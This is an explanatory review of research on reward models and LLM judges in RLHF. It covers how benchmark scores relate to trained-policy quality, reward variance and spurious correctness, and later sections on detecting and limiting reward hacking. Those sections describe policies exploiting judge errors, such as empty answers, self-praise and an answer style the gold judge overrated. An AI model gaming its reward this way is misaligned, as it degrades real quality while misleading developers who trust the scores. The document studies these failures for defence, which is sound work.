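Malik and colleagues used reinforcement learning (PPO) to train the same Tulu model with 17 different reward models, then averaged each policy's results over nine tasks. The model averaged 54.1 before training, and a version trained with DPO on similar preference data, for comparison, averaged 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores generally produced worse policies. But those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO version, so a higher score within that range made almost no difference. The researchers reported the best checkpoint (saved version) from each run, which may hide differences between reward models that appear only late in training.

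Several of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than this, and the policy often failed to improve. These reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy came from the Tulu line. Both lines come from the same Llama base model and differ only in their post-training. Results also fell when a reward model trained only on the Skywork preference data scored answers to prompts from the Tulu collection. Lowering the KL penalty did not close the gap for the reward models that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

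Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to "take the recipe" of a high-scoring reward model rather than the checkpoint. A developer would copy its preference data and training settings, but start the new reward model from the same line of models as the policy and include the kinds of prompts planned for reinforcement learning. Using a high-scoring reward model unchanged is more reasonable for best-of-N selection.

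The evidence for this advice comes from one policy and reward models that share its tokenizer. An earlier experiment with human voters shows that reward models from other families can also work, at least with DPO.

### What people thought of the trained models

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), the benchmark on which Whitehouse and colleagues later compared their judges. To find out which PPE measures predict training results, Frick and colleagues used each of nine reward models to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

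The Llama model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them all. Each preference pair used the reward model's top-scoring answer as the chosen one and a random other answer as the rejected one. After DPO on these pairs, the nine policies were deployed on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two anonymous answers. Users cast 12,190 votes in six days.

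The table shows two of PPE's measures on difficult prompts: how often the reward model agreed with a human vote on a pair of answers, and how closely its ranking of 20 chat models matched the human ranking, where 1 is perfect. The last column gives the trained policy's Arena score.

| Reward model | Agreement on pairs | Match in ranking models | Policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
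| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| None (the starting model) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

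The best policy would win about 55% of votes against the starting model. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest at 340 billion parameters, did not measurably improve the policy. InternLM2-7B produced a clearly better policy than the 20-billion-parameter version, even though InternLM2 and the Llama policy belong to different model families.

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 chat models almost exactly as people did, but it had the lowest agreement with them on individual pairs, and training with it did not improve the policy. A judge can make many mistakes on single answers and still rank models well, because they partly average out over thousands of comparisons. During training, however, each mistake affects what the policy learns. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues' summary of their project, suggests choosing a judge for training by its accuracy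 on pairs, and a judge for comparing models by how closely its rankings match people's.

Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of the Arena scores, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to about 0.80 when the researchers scored each reward model by its weaker prompt categories instead of its average. They attribute this to a policy's ability to exploit a weakness in any domain during training. Among these reward models, scores on the older benchmark, RewardBench, correlated negatively with the Arena scores.

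These correlations are uncertain. With only nine reward models, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers picked the best of many measures they tried. DPO results are also easier to predict from a benchmark score, because the judge labels answers once, before training begins, and never has to score what the policy writes later. The sizes of the judge's scores don't matter either, because DPO uses only the labels.

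### Accurate judges that train a policy slowly

In reinforcement learning, the sizes do matter. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still be nearly useless for training if its scores are too close together. They measure this with *reward variance*:

variance = average of (r(y) − r̄)²

Here y is an answer that the policy writes to a given prompt, r(y) is its score, and r̄ is the policy's average score on that prompt. Reward variance also equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled answers. It therefore depends on the policy as well as the judge. A judge may clearly separate good answers from terrible ones, but that doesn't help train a policy that never writes terrible answers.

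Suppose the policy writes four apology notes with equal probability, and two judges score them:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Best note | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Second-best note | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Third-best note | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Worst note | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy over the six pairs | 100% | 83% |
| Reward variance | 0.000125 | 0.125 |

Judge A makes no mistakes, while Judge B puts the two best notes in the wrong order. But Judge B's scores have 1,000 times the variance and train the policy much more strongly to avoid the two bad notes.

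Razin and colleagues prove that low variance slows training. Their main theorem gives a minimum time for the policy's average reward to rise by a fixed amount:

time ≥ C × (average variance)^(−1/3)

The average is over the training prompts, with answers from the initial policy. C depends on other features of the setup, such as answer length and the strength of the KL penalty. If Judges A and B showed the same contrast on every prompt, the minimum time would be ten times longer with Judge A. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the judge's own scores.

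The proof relies on how a language model turns its internal values into probabilities. When all likely answers earn nearly the same reward, changing their probabilities hardly changes the average reward, so the gradient is close to zero. The proof also shows that the higher derivatives are small, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training starts.

A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that improves true quality arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one that improves it fast. The inaccurate one works because it scores one good answer far above everything else, so training moves the policy towards that answer despite mistakes in ranking the rest. Accuracy alone therefore cannot determine which judge is better for training. A third theorem shows that the better of two judges can depend on the starting policy.

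All three theorems assume extremely small training steps and exact gradients, but real training estimates gradients from a sample of answers. The second and third also assume that the policy has a separate parameter for every possible answer. A real language model uses the same parameters for all answers, so training on one answer affects many others.

Razin and colleagues therefore ran experiments with real language models. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and the scores of ArmoRM stood in for true quality. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers. They also made a version of ArmoRM that kept its ranking but squeezed its scores together. The table shows three of the five mixtures, with every model's rewards on a common scale:

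| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models even raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training this advantage disappeared, because true quality levelled off sooner under imperfect reward models and sometimes fell.

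After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true quality, and a combination of variance and accuracy reached 0.94. Accuracy alone correlated negatively, partly because the comparison included a perfectly accurate model designed to have low variance. The contrast between the last two columns is more informative. A benchmark made of other models' answers would favour the reward model trained on such answers, but that model was the least accurate of the three on the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this profile trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

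High variance in a reward model's scores isn't enough for good training either. In an experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own scores the most. But it was inaccurate, and true quality did not rise as much.

GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, which may solve the problem of low variance. Judge A's scores become +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same values they would become if the gaps between the original scores were 100 times wider. However, the theorems don't cover this division, and the experiment with squeezed scores used RLOO, a related method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

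But dividing by a small number enlarges noise as much as real differences. If an LLM judge's scores vary by 0.02 from one call to the next, gaps of 0.01 between answers will be mostly noise, and GRPO will turn that noise into full-sized updates. Razin and colleagues similarly warn about simply multiplying all rewards, which didn't change the results in their preliminary tests. They also report that the theory's implications held in experiments with GRPO.

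### Mistakes that matter and mistakes that don't

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, analyses which answers become more likely during training. In general, an answer becomes more likely only if its reward is above the policy's current average, and it does so faster if the policy already writes it often. Overrating a bad answer is therefore mostly harmless if its score is still below average, or if the policy almost never writes it.

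Some judge errors can improve training. Suppose the policy often writes a bland but acceptable apology note and very rarely an excellent one. If the judge correctly scores the bland note fairly high, training makes that note even more common, and the excellent one may become rarer for a long time. Shang and colleagues simulated such a case with rewards of 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for everything else. With these accurate rewards, the policy stalled at the mediocre answer. When they lowered the mediocre answer's reward to −1, the policy moved straight to the best one.

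They used this analysis to design a modified accuracy score that does not penalize a judge for ranking a worse answer above a better one if all the worse answers in the example still score below the policy's average. To test it, they trained four small policies with 13 reward models each and again used ArmoRM as the measure of true quality. The modified score usually predicted gains better than ordinary accuracy, but no version had a correlation with gains above 0.4, and some correlations were negative. The trends were similar when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2.

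This is a much weaker link than the 0.77 in Frick and colleagues' experiment. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the reason, but it may be partly that DPO requires less of a judge.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found that two generative reward models with almost identical benchmark scores had opposite effects in training. They trained one Qwen3-8B policy with Qwen3-14B, a general model, and another with RRM-32B, a specialised judge, using the same setup. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of chat, science, code and precise instruction following, while the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

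To explain the difference, Lai and colleagues looked at the reasons the judges gave. In one of their examples, a user writes that a presentation went terribly, and the better answer is sympathetic while the worse one is clinical. A judge picks the sympathetic answer because it uses a bulleted list. An ordinary benchmark counts this choice as correct, but in training the judge may reward bulleted lists whether or not the answer is sympathetic.

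The researchers call this *spurious correctness* and measure it as a share of the right verdicts:

spurious correctness = right verdicts with wrong reasons / all right verdicts

They had Gemini 3 Pro write reference reasons for each pair, based on the known label or on human reviewers' comments. Gemini then checked whether the judge had identified the same decisive differences. The test pairs came from HelpSteer3 (a collection of human preferences), RewardBench 2 and the human votes in PPE:

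| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Spurious correctness on RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Spurious correctness on PPE | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Lai and colleagues also define a *fidelity score*, the share of all pairs on which a judge gets both the verdict and the reasons right. On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B scores 44.5% and RRM-32B scores 30.6%.

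The remedy, R-Align, trains the judge by giving it the verdict reward only if its reasons also match the reference. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b checks the reasons during training because Gemini would cost too much. StepFun's penalty for flawed reasoning in Step 3.5 Flash is based on a similar idea.

The next table shows results for two versions of Qwen3-14B, each trained as a judge in one of the two ways and then used to train the Qwen3-8B policy. Before this training, the policy averaged 53.9 over eight tests.

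| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no further training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| With the usual verdict reward | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| With R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

The usual reward made the judge slightly more accurate but made its reasons worse. R-Align improved both accuracy and reasons, and produced the best policy. The pattern was similar with an 8-billion-parameter judge, with averages of 58.1, 57.6 and 59.7.

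Almost all of the policy's gain came from chat tests graded by other LLM judges. On one of these tests, Arena-Hard v2, its score rose from 26.5 to 60.2 with the larger R-Align judge. Its scores in mathematics, science and code fell slightly.

Across all seven judges, fidelity had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the policy's average score, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. This gap depends heavily on the collapse of the policy trained with RRM-32B. Without that judge, the published scores give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy, a difference that could be due to chance with so few judges. Accuracy tracked small differences between related judges reasonably well but did not predict the collapse under RRM-32B.

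Strictly comparing a judge's reasons with one reference can mark good reasons wrong, since two people can prefer the same apology note for different good reasons. Lai and colleagues consider this a minor problem because strong models such as GPT-5 mostly agree with the references. A judge's written reasons may also differ from what determined its verdict, in which case better explanations would not necessarily produce better rewards.

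### Grades, verdicts and ties

The same judge can be more or less useful as a reward depending on how it has to answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues varied the instructions and kept the judge fixed in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026). They trained two small Qwen policies with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. For every criterion, the judge either answered true or false or gave a grade from 0 to 10. They ran this comparison with two judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the stronger gpt-oss-20b, and used gpt-oss-120b to grade the finished policies.

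The less accurate way of judging usually produced the better policy. Grades produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger judge, but did not make the judges consistently more accurate. With gpt-oss-20b, grades were less accurate in all four settings, measured against a majority vote of three stronger models.

Tied rewards are a likely explanation. In the study's example, a policy writes eight answers to one question. Six get a reward of 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0. The eight answers form 28 pairs, and in 15 of them both answers have a reward of 0.8, so the tie rate is 15/28, or 53.6%.

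GRPO subtracts the group's average, 0.675, from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, about 0.263. Each of the six answers scored 0.8 gets an advantage of +0.47, the answer scored 0.6 gets −0.28, and the answer scored 0 gets −2.56. The policy learns to avoid the answer scored 0 but gets no information about which of the six is best.

True-or-false verdicts cause many ties because two answers that satisfy the same criteria always get the same reward. Two apology notes may both earn a "true" for sounding warm, while a judge that gives grades can score one 9 and the other 6. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, grades lowered the tie rate in all eight settings. In seven, they also left fewer groups with identical rewards, from which the policy learns nothing. Grades were more stable when the researchers repeated the same request.

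Grades have a modest advantage, winning 10 of 16 comparisons. That could easily be chance, and many of the differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. With the weaker judge, grades won only three of eight comparisons. A weak judge may give answers different grades without ranking them correctly, and GRPO then treats those arbitrary differences as real.

Two other choices in the study affected training. Asking for the verdict before the critique gave the best policy in 12 of 16 settings. The benefit was greatest with the weaker judge, perhaps because a bad critique can lead it to a bad verdict. Wu and colleagues found the opposite for judges they had trained to reason. Marking all the criteria in one call saves compute, but it increased ties, usually lowered accuracy and gave the better policy in only six of 16 comparisons.

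Turning pairwise verdicts into rewards can also waste information. In *RRC*, a generative reward model ranked answers much better than a scalar one trained on the same data, but most of this advantage disappeared when the two were used as rewards. The usual reward, as at StepFun, is the judge's probability that an answer beats a reference answer. After the judge has written out its reasoning, that probability is often close to 0 or 1, so many answers get nearly the same reward. *RRC* instead ranks each answer by how many of the policy's other answers it beats, or compares it with several reference answers. With ranking, the policy scored 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test, compared with 35.8% using the probability method. On MMLU-Redux, a knowledge test, it scored 57.3% compared with 52.9%.

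Finer rewards can also make training worse. Shang and colleagues trained a small Qwen policy on prompts with two precise instructions, such as starting the answer with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a full point only when the policy followed both. If the policy already followed one instruction much more often than the other, it sometimes learned only the easier one from half points, but could learn both from the all-or-nothing reward. If the two were about equally hard, either reward usually worked. An all-or-nothing reward requires the policy to succeed occasionally at the start, because otherwise every answer in the group gets a zero.

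## Using a judge as the reward, and detecting when the model exploits it

A judge's reward is an estimate of an answer's quality, so raising it through reinforcement learning improves real quality only while the estimate stays accurate. In each round of GRPO, the policy writes a group of answers, such as apology notes, the judge scores them, and an update favours those with above-average scores. The judge usually stays fixed while the policy changes with every update, so after a few hundred rounds the judge may be scoring notes unlike any in its training data.

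### Why training finds the judge's errors

A note can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it, and the update reinforces it either way. Suppose the score is the sum of the note's true quality and the judge's error. If the two are independent and normally distributed around zero, then

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance. If the two variances are equal, a note with a score of 2 has an expected quality of only 1. Half of any gain in score is then error, but quality still rises whenever the score does. Random errors like these slow training down without making the policy worse.

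Response quality falls when the judge's errors grow as training changes the policy. A judge that has learned to reward length may help at first, because the policy stops writing curt notes. But if the judge's training data included no six-paragraph apologies to a neighbour, the judge may score one even higher, even though it is too long.

Overrating does more damage here than underrating. If the judge overrates a bad kind of note, the policy writes more and more of them, whereas underrating a good kind makes the policy write fewer of them and learn more slowly. Judges that use rubrics tend to overrate, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors. One of its examples comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), which compared GPT-4o-mini with a panel of stronger models on scientific questions.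 GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited the answer on 19.8% of the criteria and wrongly denied credit on 4.4%.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Researchers had often seen policies get worse when optimised against a learned reward, but human labels cost too much for them to measure the effect carefully. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human annotators with a *gold* reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

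They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence:

KL = average of ln(P_new / P_start)

P_new and P_start are an answer's probabilities under the new and the starting policy, and the average is over the new policy's answers. With d as the square root of KL, two formulas fitted the change in gold score:

- best-of-N: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

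In both formulas, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues link α to random errors, which make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. They attribute β mostly to answers outside the proxy's training data.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score under best-of-N peaks at d = α / 2β = 2.5, with a gain of 1.25, and the gain is gone at d = 5. KL is ln N − (N − 1)/N, so the peak comes at about 1,400 answers per prompt. Choosing among 16 answers gives d = 1.35 and achieves about four-fifths of the maximum gain. Best-of-N with a small N is therefore fairly safe from the decline. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, because without a penalty KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

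Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a lower β, so the decline was milder. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs did little better than guessing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the experiments did not produce an explicit law for the amount of data.

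Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but the two scores peaked at almost the same KL. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might fail for policies that can actively manipulate the judge, which theirs could not.

### When the gold judge makes the same mistake

A newer experiment with the same design shows how the gold judge itself can fail. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. This model scored chat answers from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 examples for training smaller Qwen3 judges. Some of these judges learned to give only a score. Others learned to reason before scoring, first by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning and then through reinforcement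 learning.

The researchers then used the judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. Both the training judge and the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts. Nearly every policy ended up with almost the maximum score from its training judge. The gold judge's scores depended on how the training judge had learned:

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' scores from the gold judge |
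|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, score only | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| Qwen3-14B, score only, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, without imitating the gold judge | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, after imitating the gold judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, after imitating the gold judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, on which 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. A developer could not have used it to choose judges, since the 4-billion-parameter judge in the fourth row agreed with the gold judge less than either 14-billion-parameter judge did. With a larger score-only judge, the peak was higher and the fall came later, but it still happened.

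Reasoning judges do not seem to have solved the problem, despite the gold judge's high scores. Those scores rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers from a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters and found that it had settled on one way of answering that the gold judge badly overrated. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to correct this, without success.

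A public benchmark had the same weakness. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a fixed model's answer, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and close to OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's difficult technical prompts, but another Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 86.2% there. The policies that started from Qwen models did not score as high.

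A likely explanation is that the training judges learned the gold judge's errors along with its reasoning, so a policy that learned to exploit the training judge also exploited the gold judge. The judges that had not imitated this reasoning probably made different errors, so the gold judge could detect when a policy exploited them. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b may share weaknesses because both come from OpenAI, so the experiment doesn't show whether a judge from another developer would have caught the problem.

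### Checking the policy with two judges

A developer can run the same kind of comparison during ordinary training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 policies on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another developer, mark the policy's answers on a separate benchmark. Claude costs about 20 times as much per token, which is affordable for occasional tests but not for every training answer.

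They tracked three quantities on the benchmark:

- the *gold score*, which is the stronger judge's score
- the *gap* between the training judge's score and the gold score
- the share of criteria *wrongly credited*, meaning that the training judge marked them as satisfied and the gold judge did not

They also recorded the reward on the training questions, to make sure that a safeguard wasn't merely slowing the policy's learning.

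In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter policy, both judges' scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. In the science run, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak.

The following invented results show how a developer would use such a check:

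| Step | Training judge | Gold score | Gap | Wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52% | 40% | 12 | 14% |
| 200 | 60% | 46% | 14 | 16% |
| 300 | 66% | 49% | 17 | 19% |
| 400 | 71% | 48% | 23 | 25% |
| 500 | 76% | 44% | 32 | 33% |
| 600 | 80% | 39% | 41 | 42% |

The developer should keep the checkpoint from step 300. At step 400, the gold score has dropped by only one point, which could be chance, but the gap and the share of wrongly credited criteria have both jumped. The drop at step 500 confirms the decline, so the developer can stop training there. Someone watching only the training judge would have kept the policy from step 600, which is worse than the one from step 100.

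When all criteria count equally, the gap is the share wrongly credited minus the share wrongly denied. At step 300, the training judge wrongly credits 19% of the criteria and wrongly denies 2%, so the gap is 17 percentage points. Tracking wrongly credited criteria separately is useful because the two kinds of error can cancel out in the gap.

The warning sign is the change in the gap. Its size means little, because one judge may simply be more lenient. Suppose each judge has a constant bias:

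- training judge's score = quality + a
- gold score = quality + b

If two judges each score a response as its true quality plus a constant bias, a for one judge and b for the other, the gap between their scores is always a − b, and both scores rise and fall with quality. So if one score rises while the other falls, at least one judge's error must be changing as the policy changes.

The check alone doesn't show which judge is wrong. If the gold judge gave long answers lower scores and the policy's answers kept growing, the gold score could fall with no real loss of quality. Yang and colleagues also looked at the answers. Late in training, they were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer in the science run reached the length limit. This is good evidence that the fall in the gold score reflected a real decline in quality.

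The more serious weakness is an error that both judges share. Call it c, and suppose it grows during training:

- training judge's score = quality + a + c
- gold score = quality + b + c

The gap is still a − b. If quality falls by 10 points while c grows by 20, both scores rise by 10, so the policy appears to improve. Something like this happened in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

Judges can also share an error because they use the same rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy on medical questions with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, then had a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compare it with the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. In a sample of the rubrics,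 about 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain and 9% to checking correctness or penalising unwanted content.

A gold judge should therefore come from a different developer than the training judge, and some of its tests should use criteria other than the training criteria, or none. The benchmark rubrics in *Rubric Dropout* shared no criteria with the training rubrics. A person should also read a sample of answers at each checkpoint, particularly after a sudden jump in the gold score.

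### Predicting which errors a policy will exploit

A developer can look for dangerous errors before training starts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that compare a mathematics answer with the known result. They listed 14 kinds of answer that contain no solution, such as a bare claim to be correct, and measured two things for each: how often the starting policy wrote it and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying these gives its *exposure*, the expected number of wrongly rewarded answers per training step:

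exposure = answers per step × share of answers of this kind × share the judge accepts

Their policy wrote 256 answers per step. If 4% of those answers contain one kind of error and the judge accepts 30% of them, the exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.3, or about 3.1 wrongly accepted answers per step. If another kind of error appears in only 0.3% of answers but the judge accepts 90% of them, the exposure is about 0.7. Testing the judge alone would make the second error look more dangerous, but the policy will probably exploit the first one sooner because that error is rewarded more often.

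The policy exploited a judge's error in 12 of the 36 main training runs, which used seven judges. The first error it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six, and it was the most common kind of answer in only two. Lyu and colleagues then did six runs with pairs of errors for which exposure disagreed with one of the simpler measures. Exposure correctly predicted which error the policy would exploit in all six.

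A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether the policy would exploit it. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged the policy's ordinary answers with 93.3% accuracy, and a verifier fine-tuned from it scored 97.9%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original model in one of three. The fine-tuned verifier accepted some empty answers far more often than the original did.

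All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. Early in training, the judges that proved vulnerable accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and about two-thirds of the answers to easy ones. GRPO gives an accepted answer more weight when most of its group fails, so an answer that fooled the judge received about 2.6 times as much weight on a hard problem as on an easy one. Developers often prefer hard problems because the policy learns little from easy ones, but this choice also makes the judge's errors more harmful.

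These results come from one small policy and a list of known tricks. The policy almost never used the tricks on its own, so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data. In control runs without these additions, it exploited nothing within 300 steps. Exposure is therefore a good way to rank errors that a developer already knows about, but it can't reveal the kind of strategy Liu and colleagues' policies developed after many hundreds of steps. Blocking a known error may not help for long. In two runs where the researchers blocked the error the policy had previously exploited, it took only 10 and 20 steps longer to exploit another.

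*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) added a known bias to a rubric judge by giving a bonus for a particular feature, such as self-praise. Recording the score with and without the bonus showed when the policy began to exploit it. This happened in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. The policy exploited a feature sooner if its better answers already tended to have it. With instruction-following data, exploitation began at step 116 for certain words, step 301 for a fixed format and step 478 for self-praise, which mostly appeared in worse answers. As the policy learns to write better answers, it probably also produces more of the features that accompany them, and so receives the bonus more often.

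The self-praise run also shows why a general chat benchmark is a poor way to detect exploitation. The policy scored much lower than one trained without the bonus on a test of instruction following (23.7 against 33.3), but slightly higher on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers (10.5 against 8.5).

Wang and colleagues also built an LLM agent that searches training logs for the start of exploitation. *Checking the Checkers* reports that an auditing agent with no access to the judge flagged all six hacked runs in one experiment. An agent like this could supplement the two-judge check with little extra compute, if it rarely raises false alarms on healthy runs.

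### How well the safeguards work

The KL penalty is the most common safeguard, but the evidence for it is weak. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it made the gold score level off sooner, much like stopping early, but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with their largest score-only judge, and the policy exploited the judge every time. A penalty can still give the developer more time to notice a problem.

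Early stopping works better, provided the stopping signal doesn't come from the training judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the training reward was still rising at or near the last checkpoint, long after the panel's score had peaked. They also found a signal that doesn't require a second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how much less probable those answers are without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. The signal tracked the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run, and its best point was always within 100 steps of the panel's. However, the panel used the same rubrics, so this signal would probably miss faults in the rubrics themselves.

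A stronger training judge reduces the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the training judge had begun to credit between one checkpoint and the next. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The results for R-Align suggest that better reasons from the judge may help, as well as better verdicts. But gpt-oss-120b was also the training judge in the run where the panel, when judging without the rubrics, preferred the original model, so a stronger judge cannot make up for a bad rubric.

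Rubrics can be harder to exploit if they keep changing. Yang and colleagues' method, Rubric Dropout, leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary to look well organised, then earns nothing on the steps that omit it. All answers in a group face the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. The table shows gold scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy, with the late average covering steps 400 to 600:

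| Criteria left out | Medical, peak | Medical, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not stop it. In science, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a much better policy than training to the end with dropout. The method is most useful when a developer can't test often enough to find the peak. In medicine, leaving out 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse late average than leaving out none. Almost every result comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

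Many rubrics state the same requirement more than once, which weakens the method. If two criteria both ask for a clear structure and each has a 50% chance of being dropped independently, both are missing on only a quarter of the training steps. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to half. This change improved the late gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, depending on the subject and the policy's size.

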